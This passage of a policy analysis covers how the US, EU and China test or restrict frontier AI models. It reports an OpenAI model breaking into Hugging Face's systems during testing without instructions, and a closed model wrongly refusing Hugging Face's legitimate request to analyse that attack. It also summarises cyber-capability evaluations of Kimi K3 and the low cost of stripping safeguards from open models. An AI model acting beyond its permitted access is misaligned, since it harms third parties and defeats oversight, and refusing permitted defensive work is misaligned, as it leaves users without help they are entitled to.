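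A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Violating the order could cost the developer up to $10 million a day.

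Under the July bill, a developer could release a model unless the secretary found that it posed an imminent danger. An aircraft maker, by contrast, has to show that a new design is safe before it can carry passengers. The bill would also make the secretary's orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department might have had to use this procedure against Anthropic, at least if it cited that kind of risk.

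The FRONTIER Act, which is before the U.S. Congress, would cover any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a large enough model, whatever its nationality. It would also cover open-weight models, and releasing a model's weights could require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. But a Chinese laboratory that fell short of the "very large" class would not need a licensed verifier, however capable its model. Enforcement would also be harder, because the emergency orders bind developers and might not stop an American cloud company that runs downloaded weights but did not train the model.

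By mid-September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes and would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The main dispute was over who would run the tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). No text had appeared, so it was unclear whether the bill would cover Chinese or open-weight models. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own principles, which include federal testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

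On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence under the bill, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei's essay had asked for authorised testers and government power to block releases, so safety advocates had some reason to call the draft weak. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

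The strictest proposals came at the start of December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in the same period, and the new version would leave stronger state laws in force.

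| Proposal | Stage in early December 2026 | Who examines the model | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Essay and company proposal | Public agency or authorised private testers | Yes, over four named risks |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | In House committees since July 23 | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Yes, by temporary emergency order |
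| FRONTIER Act, revised | New text from Trahan, without Obernolte's formal support | Independent verifiers | Yes |
| Senate negotiators' draft | No published text; talks stalled in September | In dispute | Yes, subject to court challenge |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Company draft under revision | Evaluators without a licence | Only by persuading a court |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Independent verifiers | Yes, release needs approval |
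| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators | Yes |

None of these bills is law. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again in a Congress under Democratic control. Hashim and colleagues point out that even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it would take effect only after 18 months, longer than many models stay at the frontier.

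### European developers' duty to test themselves

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest model duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or learning that it will be reached, which can be well before the model is finished. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can add models below the threshold to the class.

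The developer must then evaluate the model, partly by attacking it as a hostile user would, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not specify most of the method. The code of practice that Meta refused to sign gives more detail. Companies that signed its safety chapter examine every covered model for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people. They send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The code also calls for independent evaluators, but a company does not need them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find anyone qualified.

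The AI Office does not approve the model at any point, so a developer can launch once it has done its evaluation and written its report. The EU treats many ordinary products this way. A toy manufacturer usually checks its own toy against the rules, declares that it complies and puts it on sale, and the authorities step in if they find a problem. This keeps the delay short, but the company that profits from the launch also judges whether the model is ready.

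The Commission's new enforcement powers partly make up for this. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists issues an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or take it off the market. It can also fine a developer that refuses access. But the Commission uses these powers to investigate particular models, so a dangerous one could go on sale before anyone there had examined it closely.

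The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A developer from outside the Union must first appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the technical documents and answers the authorities' questions. If the developer appears to be breaking its obligations, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives European officials someone within their jurisdiction, though the developer's money and engineers may be in California or Beijing.

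The EU AI Act exempts developers who publish their weights under a free licence from some documentation requirements, unless the model carries systemic risk. The Act's preamble lists direct download among the ways of placing a model on the market. If Kimi K3 is above the threshold for systemic risk, Moonshot must therefore carry out the same evaluation as OpenAI does for its models. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in the summer of 2026 but left these requirements in force. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

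### How Chinese registration became a licence

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023, two years before the EU's duties for AI models. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers almost every general chatbot. The Measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

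In practice, companies need clearance from China's regulator before launch, although the written rules treat registration as only a filing. The procedure comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that arrange a news feed. Those rules gave companies ten working days after launch to register. An early draft of the 2023 Measures required the security assessment before launch, and the regulator insisted on this even though the final text left out the timing. Baidu and several competitors opened their chatbots to the general public at the end of August 2023, after they had cleared the process, and later companies have also had to wait for clearance. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

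Officials do some of the testing themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were putting batches of questions to models from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the process took months. This kind of uncertainty can be a greater burden on a developer than the tests themselves.

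A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks that the assessment should cover. The first group concerns violations of "core socialist values", and others include discrimination, unfair business practices and infringements of personal rights. A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. To discourage overcaution, the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of another set of questions that it should answer. A model that is expert at breaking into computer networks could still meet all these targets.

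A service that fails cannot launch until its developer fixes the problem and the regulator accepts the result. After launch, the authorities can order a provider to correct its service or suspend it. A business that builds on a registered model usually follows a simpler procedure with the local authorities. The rules are less suited to open-weight models because the duty to register applies to public services, not to downloadable model files.

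Foreign developers that serve the Chinese public must meet the same conditions, and the regulator can have their services blocked if they do not. Under the 2024 standard, companies building on someone else's foundation model also had to use a registered one, which in effect shut out American models. But OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves chosen not to serve customers in China, so Chinese regulators have seldom had to exclude them. China has therefore used access to its market mainly to control what its public can read, and has learned little about the dangers of American models by doing so.

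Chinese officials have begun to pay attention to those dangers. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, first published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The framework is guidance and the new article in the law is very general, so neither adds a test for biological or cyber capabilities to registration. China's regulator already examines models before launch and companies are used to waiting, which would make such a test easier to add. China would still need testers who understand biology and hacking, which takes quite different skills from spotting forbidden political content.

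### What came from the market and what from jurisdiction

China has the strongest control over releases, though it is hard to say how much of that control comes from its market. Baidu needs Chinese customers, but as a Chinese company it would have to obey a direct order from Beijing even if it earned all its money abroad. The registration rule gives the authorities a convenient time to use power they already have.

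The United States has obtained its tests from American companies without making testing a condition of sale. The agreements with CAISI are voluntary, and the powers the government could fall back on apply to developers as American exporters and contractors. The government has not yet made foreign developers' access to American customers conditional on a safety test, even though many would find that market very hard to give up. The FRONTIER Act would impose duties on some foreign developers, but its heaviest requirements would fall mostly on large American companies, over which the government already has power.

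Market access has mattered most in the EU, which has no frontier developer of its own to command. The EU has used it to obtain advance notice of powerful models, safety reports, local representatives and a right to inspect, mostly from American companies. European lawmakers settled for self-assessment, partly because they were used to regulating products that way, so the EU's requirements do not show how much more it could have demanded. No American or Chinese developer has yet had to choose between giving a foreign government's testers a frontier model and losing its European or American customers.

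## Downloadable models and developers who do not need the market

A country that bans sales of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. The US government faced this problem in the summer of 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI gave away a model that competed with some of the best American ones.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. According to Just Security, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable American models. Moonshot's own results generally placed K3 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

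On July 22, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of having "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Moonshot denied the charge and credited its own innovations. China's Commerce Ministry also rejected it and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert judged from the timeline that Fable 5 probably played no part. The dispute concerns property, and a model can be dangerous whether or not its developer copied it.

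In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may supply to the companies named on it. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked both ideas, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). After K3 appeared, the administration discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies' dealings with Chinese developers of open models, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

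Government testers at the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23 and updated it in August. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in software that powers the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32 percent. The most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 24 percent. K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most cyber-capable models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

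The testers also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it a way in. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The assessment did not cover biological weapons or loss of control, and K3's overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark.

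The assessment first appeared four days before the weights. Governments can therefore test an open-weight model before its weights are released if the developer offers it as a service first. But no American law let officials delay the release, and Moonshot published the weights on July 27. K3's performance was well below the frontier, so the cyber results might not have justified a delay anyway.

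On July 24 a group of American companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open-weight models. By August 3 more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The letter does not mention China. It argues that open weights increase competition and help defenders find flaws, but concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Nearly 200 startups separately asked the administration not to cut off access to Chinese models, The Next Web reported.

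Both sides had money at stake. Many signatories sell chips or cloud computing, or build products on open models. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models compete with the Chinese ones, had pressed for restrictions on national security grounds. Anthropic says it opposes a blanket ban on open weights and wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

The administration then backed away from a ban. Its August framework for voluntary testing says that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Congress was considering narrower measures. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying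 or using Chinese models, and a section of the Senate's defence bill would do the same for the Defense Department.

In November the administration tightened the rules on remote access to American chips (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). It was also considering requiring American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). A disclosure rule might embarrass some companies into switching, but it would not require anyone to test a model.

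### What a ban would reach

The Commerce Department already has a power it could use against hosts. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes the department's programme for information and communications technology, which could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese services. The department used this power in June 2024 to ban the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, and in January 2025 against a whole category of products, connected-vehicle technology from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

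The effect on K3 would depend on who was running it.

| Who runs or supplies K3 | What a US ban could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, selling online to Americans | Stop payments and block the service | Access through foreign intermediaries |
| An American cloud company | Stop it from offering K3 | Cloud services abroad |
| A model-hosting site under US law | Make it remove the files | Earlier downloads and foreign sites |
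| An American company using its own servers | Make the use illegal | Copies that inspectors cannot identify |
| A user abroad with a copy | Very little | The model, unchanged |

K3's size makes hosts more important. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. NVIDIA lists its Blackwell chips as the supported hardware. Most people who want to use K3 therefore have to rent access from a host, and a ban on hosting would make that harder. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that other open-weight models are small enough for a personal device. Users who have downloaded one of these models no longer need a host.

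Large companies would probably obey a ban, because they have auditors and lawyers, and government contracts to protect, but some might break it unknowingly. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China warns that developers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees compare this problem to the one posed by equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American telephone networks. Huawei's equipment is easier to find than a renamed model, however, because inspectors can locate a radio on a mobile phone mast.

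Moonshot would lose American revenue from a ban even though K3 is free to download. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. American cloud companies could therefore become paying partners. By the inequality given earlier, Moonshot would accept a test if their fees and its direct American sales were worth more than the cost of complying.

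A ban that came too late for K3 could still influence Moonshot's next release. A state could threaten to bar American hosts from paying for any of the company's models if it publishes another one untested. The threat would work only if Moonshot expected to keep needing American revenue.

### Testing before hosting

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes requiring cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to confirm that a foreign open-weight model has a safety certificate before they host it. A neutral standards body would set limits on the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test models against those limits and certify the ones that passed. American models would face the same tests.

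The scheme does not depend on Moonshot's cooperation, because the duty falls on the host. An auditor can download the weights once they are public, but by then criminals can too. Testing the model before publication requires the developer to hand it over early, or at least to offer it as a service first, as Moonshot did. In return, American hosts could offer the model from its first day.

MacCarthy leaves open who would pay for the certification test. A developer that gives its models away may decide that certification is not worth the money. If a host pays, its competitors can use the same certificate for free. Suppose a test costs $2 million and ten hosts would each earn $500,000 from the model. Together they would gain $5 million, but none would pay for the test alone. The hosts could share the bill, or the government could pay it. The same Just Security article estimates that $60 million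 a year would give CAISI a robust capacity, including regular evaluations of Chinese models.

A host can reliably check whether a file is identical to the certified one by computing its hash, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint. But changing a single parameter changes the hash, and users modify open models all the time, so each version would need a new decision. Retesting them all would overwhelm the auditors, while letting every version inherit the original certificate would admit copies that someone had deliberately made dangerous.

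One possible definition of such copies comes from the Senate's defence bill, which, according to Zhou, covers models "substantially derived" from a restricted one through further training, compression, merging or distillation. A host could often recognise a lightly modified copy by comparing its weights with the original's. A distilled model would be much harder to recognise because it may share no weights with the original. The dispute over K3 shows that a charge of distillation is hard to settle even when a government makes it.

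Whether K3 passes could depend on the choice of test. It might pass a test that capped dangerous cyber capabilities near the level of the best American models, but it would probably fail one that required a model to refuse to help with hacking. Refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model, because users who run it themselves can get around its safeguards, as CAISI noted in its evaluation of GLM-5.2. The House committees put the cost of removing the safeguards from a newer Zhipu model at a few thousand dollars in computing.

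Auditors would therefore have to judge an open-weight model by what it can do without its safeguards. A closed model with the same abilities might pass, since its developer can control access and watch for misuse. As models improve, a fixed limit on capabilities would exclude more open-weight models, including American ones. The signatories of the July letter would have good reason to object, even though MacCarthy's plan treats domestic and foreign developers alike.

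If American sites refused to host K3, Moonshot could host the files in China or elsewhere, and Americans could download them from there. The government could order internet providers to block the largest foreign sites, but users could still share the files among themselves. The rule would have more effect on foreign cloud companies that want American customers, because they would risk losing access to the American market. Little would change for people outside the United States unless their own governments adopted the same rule.

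Despite these gaps, a hosting rule would improve on what hosts do now. Microsoft said it had tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, before hosting it. It now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves safety evaluation to the customer. A certificate would at least give businesses that rent such a model some independent evidence about its risks.

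*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes a slower route. The government would publish test results, develop voluntary standards and then use the evidence to restrict particular models or uses. This would avoid delaying every foreign model for an audit. However, the article also proposes testing for ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, and predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to passing. Users may well want to know about political bias, but a hosting rule that excluded models for it would resemble China's own content controls and make the safety results easier to dismiss as protectionism.

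### The cost to American companies

AsiaOne reported that the three most used models in October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many models, were Chinese. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use there. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably watch prices closely, so their choices may not reflect the whole market. OpenRouter's figures also exclude models that companies run on their own servers.

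Estimates for startups are higher but less reliable. A letter from U.S. Senator Tom Cotton cites a report that nearly 80 percent of American startups build applications on Chinese models. MacCarthy quotes a venture capitalist who said there was an 80 percent chance that startups were using a Chinese open-source model. The similarity suggests that both figures may come from one investor's impression.

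Companies depend on these models to different degrees. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent, but says its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive tasks with an American provider and give routine analysis to much cheaper Chinese models, according to Fortune (2026). Cursor, a coding platform, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. Airbnb could probably replace Qwen at some expense, while Cursor would have to rebuild part of its product. A sudden ban could bankrupt a startup with little cash, and the startups warned in their letter to the administration that it would put hundreds of them out of business.

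American alternatives to Chinese models include Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. The House committees want less use of Chinese models but concede that no American alternative matches them at the price and performance customers want. A ban would therefore push some customers towards the more expensive closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. That may explain why companies that disagree about much else signed the July letter.

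A ban could also weaken defences against hackers. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with a closed American model. The model refused because its safeguards wrongly flagged the request as a hacking attempt. Hugging Face then successfully used GLM-5.2 on its own computers. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary reposted by ChinaTechNews, adds that attackers in other countries would keep their access after an American ban. The United States would then have fewer tools for defence while facing many of the same threats.

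Most of these objections are weaker against a test. Companies could keep using models that passed, but would need time to replace those that failed. Lawmakers could reduce the disruption by exempting older and less capable models and applying the rule to new releases before customers depend on them.

### Laboratories with other sources of money

Some developers need American or European customers much less than Moonshot does. The hedge fund High-Flyer created and financed DeepSeek, so the laboratory could develop its early models without relying on sales. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers absorb heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing.

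In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority had asked the company how it handled personal data, and DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores before the order.

The app's disappearance made it harder for new users to send their conversations to DeepSeek's servers in China, but the R1 model remained available for anyone to run on their own servers. In April, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that American cloud companies, including Microsoft, were already doing so. For a privacy regulator this was a reasonable result, since a copy of R1 on a European server does not have to send any data to China. A regulator worried about R1's capabilities would have gained almost nothing, because the model has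 the same capabilities on any server.

The Entity List has not stopped such laboratories from releasing models either. Zhipu is on the list, yet Cursor and another American coding platform, Windsurf, have integrated its models. This suggests that a listing does not effectively cut off American access, although Axios described it as a way to do so. In September 2026, an American frontier developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A listing limits what Americans can supply to Zhipu, which may slow the company's work, but it does not by itself prevent people from using the models Zhipu gives away.

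Listings also require constant attention. By June 2026 the United States had made no new listings since October, its longest pause in more than a decade, according to Malay Mail (2026). The other main pressure on these laboratories is their need for advanced chips, which a later section covers. Hosting rules can reduce the laboratories' reach in a particular country, especially among businesses, even if the laboratories never respond.

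### Volunteers and criminals

Few volunteer projects can afford to train a frontier model from scratch, but it is easier to modify one that a company has released. Most do so for harmless reasons, such as adding a language or making a model run on cheaper computers, but the same methods can remove safeguards. A project that gives away its work has no sales to lose, and its contributors may live in several countries.

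Volunteers do need somewhere to publish their files and, to modify larger models, rented computers. Hosts can remove models built for hacking or close the accounts of people who repeatedly upload them. Prosecutors may have a case against contributors who knowingly help with a crime, but they would have a much weaker one against someone who published a general-purpose model that a stranger later misused. Rules aimed at volunteers would also affect university researchers who modify models to study their weaknesses, so lawmakers would probably need to exempt those researchers.

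Criminals use released models too. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the House committees cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. Even if South Korea had banned DeepSeek from its market, the attacker could have used a downloaded copy or connected from abroad.

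Criminal law applies directly to a case like this, but the police first have to identify and catch the attacker. Cloud providers can help if the attacker rents computing power, since they keep account records and can cut off suspicious customers. If the attacker uses a private machine, cloud providers see nothing, and the banks' own security becomes the main protection.

A testing rule can still limit what criminals can obtain. If a test leads a developer not to publish the weights of a dangerous model, criminals have to steal them or trick the online service into helping. The developer then needs security good enough to stop a determined thief. Governments can require such security from companies in their jurisdiction, and the EU already does for models with systemic risk. After a theft, the developer would be in much the same position as if it had published the weights, except that it might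 not know who had them.

### Models kept for internal use

A company can profit from a model it never sells, for example by using it to write software or speed up research. But most frontier developers also sell products, and a state could make permission to sell them depend on how the company tests and secures its internal models. This would give the state considerable influence over OpenAI or Anthropic but very little over a privately funded laboratory with no customers.

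OpenAI's accident with Hugging Face shows why a state might want this influence. According to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter, OpenAI's models broke in "without any instructions to take those actions". Criminal law is poorly suited to such a case because computer crime usually requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI had ordered the break-in. Hugging Face could try to sue for damages, but only after the harm was done. The more direct remedies are rules on testing and containment, such as California's law on catastrophic risks from internal use, and inspectors who can check whether the company follows them.

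Those remedies work only if a government is willing and able to enforce them against the developer. American inspectors cannot enter a laboratory in Beijing, so for now the United States learns about Chinese models mainly by testing the ones their developers release. It may have fewer to test in future. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed, with access only for approved users. Criminals would then find it harder to obtain them, but foreign testers would need permission from the developer or Beijing to examine them.

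## Foreign governments and military AI programmes

A foreign army can use a new AI model without permission from any market regulator. A country that tried to apply a testing rule to that army would face four obstacles, and overcoming one would not remove the other three.

A government cannot use market access as leverage over a foreign army that builds a model for itself and never sells it. The same can be true when a company builds a model for an army. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models reserved for national security users, since March 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A European ban on selling Claude Gov would cost Anthropic nothing, because the company does not offer it to Europeans.

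Governments also lack the authority to make one another submit to review. The United Nations Charter treats all states as legally equal. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless a treaty or custom permits it. American inspectors would therefore need China's consent to enter a Chinese army laboratory.

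Military programmes can also be kept secret, whereas a company has to announce a product to sell it, and nobody can ask to test a model they don't know exists. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its computers are doing, which also makes agreements hard to verify. Governments therefore rely heavily on espionage. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, directs American intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting information on threatening foreign AI. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

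Finally, a state can accept commercial losses for the sake of security. In the earlier example, a company with $600 million at stake kept $475 million after paying for the test. Suppose its government offers it $300 million to refuse and threatens it with $200 million in penalties for taking part. The company would then get $300 million by refusing and $275 million by taking part, so it refuses. The $300 million payment would be about 0.12% of China's official defence budget for 2025, which was about $250 billion.

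Democracies make similar choices. In April 2026 a federal appeals court declined to suspend a Pentagon ban on Anthropic while it considered the company's challenge. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The court called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during a war.

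### What state immunity protects

State immunity is the rule that one country's courts do not hear cases against another country. In 2012, the International Court of Justice traced the rule to the legal equality of states when it found that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing lawsuits over Nazi war crimes. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 makes foreign states immune from civil suits unless a listed exception applies. If Congress fined every developer that trained a large model without testing it, and the Chinese army trained an untested one in Beijing, an American court would almost certainly have to dismiss a suit to collect the fine.

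The commercial activity exception matters most for AI. It covers claims based on a foreign state's business in the United States, and on some commercial acts elsewhere that have a direct effect in the country. Courts decide whether an act is commercial by its nature rather than its purpose. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Argentina had acted commercially when it issued bonds to deal with a currency crisis, because private companies issue bonds too. Selling chatbot subscriptions to Americans would be commercial for the same reason, even if the seller's government used the revenue to buy missiles.

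The Act treats a company as part of a foreign state if the state directly owns most of its shares. Such a company is immune from lawsuits by default, but not from claims based on its American sales. The US government could therefore sue it for selling an untested model.

The exception would not expose the rest of the company's work to lawsuits in American courts. In *OBB Personenverkehr v. Sachs* (2015), a woman had bought a rail pass in the United States and lost her legs in an accident at an Austrian station. The Supreme Court held that she could not sue Austria's state railway in America because her claim was based on the accident, not the sale of the pass. By the same logic, a state-owned company's chatbot sales would not give American courts power over a military model it had trained in China.

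| Developer and activity | Could a US court hear a civil case about an untested model? | Could exclusion from the US market hurt the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign army training a model at home | No | No |
| State-owned company selling a model to Americans | Yes, about those sales | Yes, unless its government covers the loss |
| State-owned company training a military model at home | Probably not | Only if it also sells other products there |
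| Private company with a small state shareholding, selling to Americans | Yes | Yes, unless its government covers the loss |

Immunity does not give a foreign state the right to sell its products, so an American regulator could keep a state-owned company's model off the market without taking anyone to court. Collecting a fine would be harder, since American courts can generally seize only property with a commercial connection to the United States and cannot seize military property. China now takes a similar approach to immunity, with a law in force since January 2024 that lets Chinese courts hear cases about other governments' commercial activities.

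### Exemptions that governments give themselves

Governments that regulate AI usually exempt their own armed forces and intelligence agencies. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion applies to private contractors as well as armies. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents*, the Act also covers some foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. Article 2 likewise exempts these systems when their output serves only military or security purposes.

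Because the Act's military exemption includes the word "exclusively", the Act still covers some military suppliers. According to its preamble, a developer that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes must comply, as must anyone who uses a military system for civilian or police purposes, even temporarily. A general-purpose model that OpenAI offered to both European armies and the public would still have to be evaluated for systemic risk, but a version built only for an army probably would not.

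The convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a broader exemption. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and Article 3 excludes national defence from its scope. Countries also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights.

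These gaps have defensible reasons. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and a test report on a military model could reveal to an enemy what the model cannot do. Civil aviation rules similarly exclude state aircraft. But a European government that exempts its own army from a test could hardly ask China to submit a military model to the same test.

US security agencies do not have to wait for a public release test. Under NSPM-11, they must make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". They sometimes get a model before the public does. Anthropic gave government partners access to Mythos while withholding it from general release. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying Mythos around April.

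The agencies do test the models they use. The Pentagon and its cloud providers examined each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and NSPM-11 calls for standard test methods across the security agencies. However, a military tester mainly wants to know whether a model will perform the tasks it is given. Refusing to help someone break into a computer network, which is a safeguard in a public chatbot, is a defect in a tool for military hackers. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for companies supplying Claude to the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations.

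### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

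On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and so exclude it from defence work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the armed forces and the second that it was essential to them.

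After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered all federal agencies on February 27 to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

Court cases under the two statutes had opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled in the case under the older statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. She found no reasonable basis to think Anthropic would do so, and held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down.

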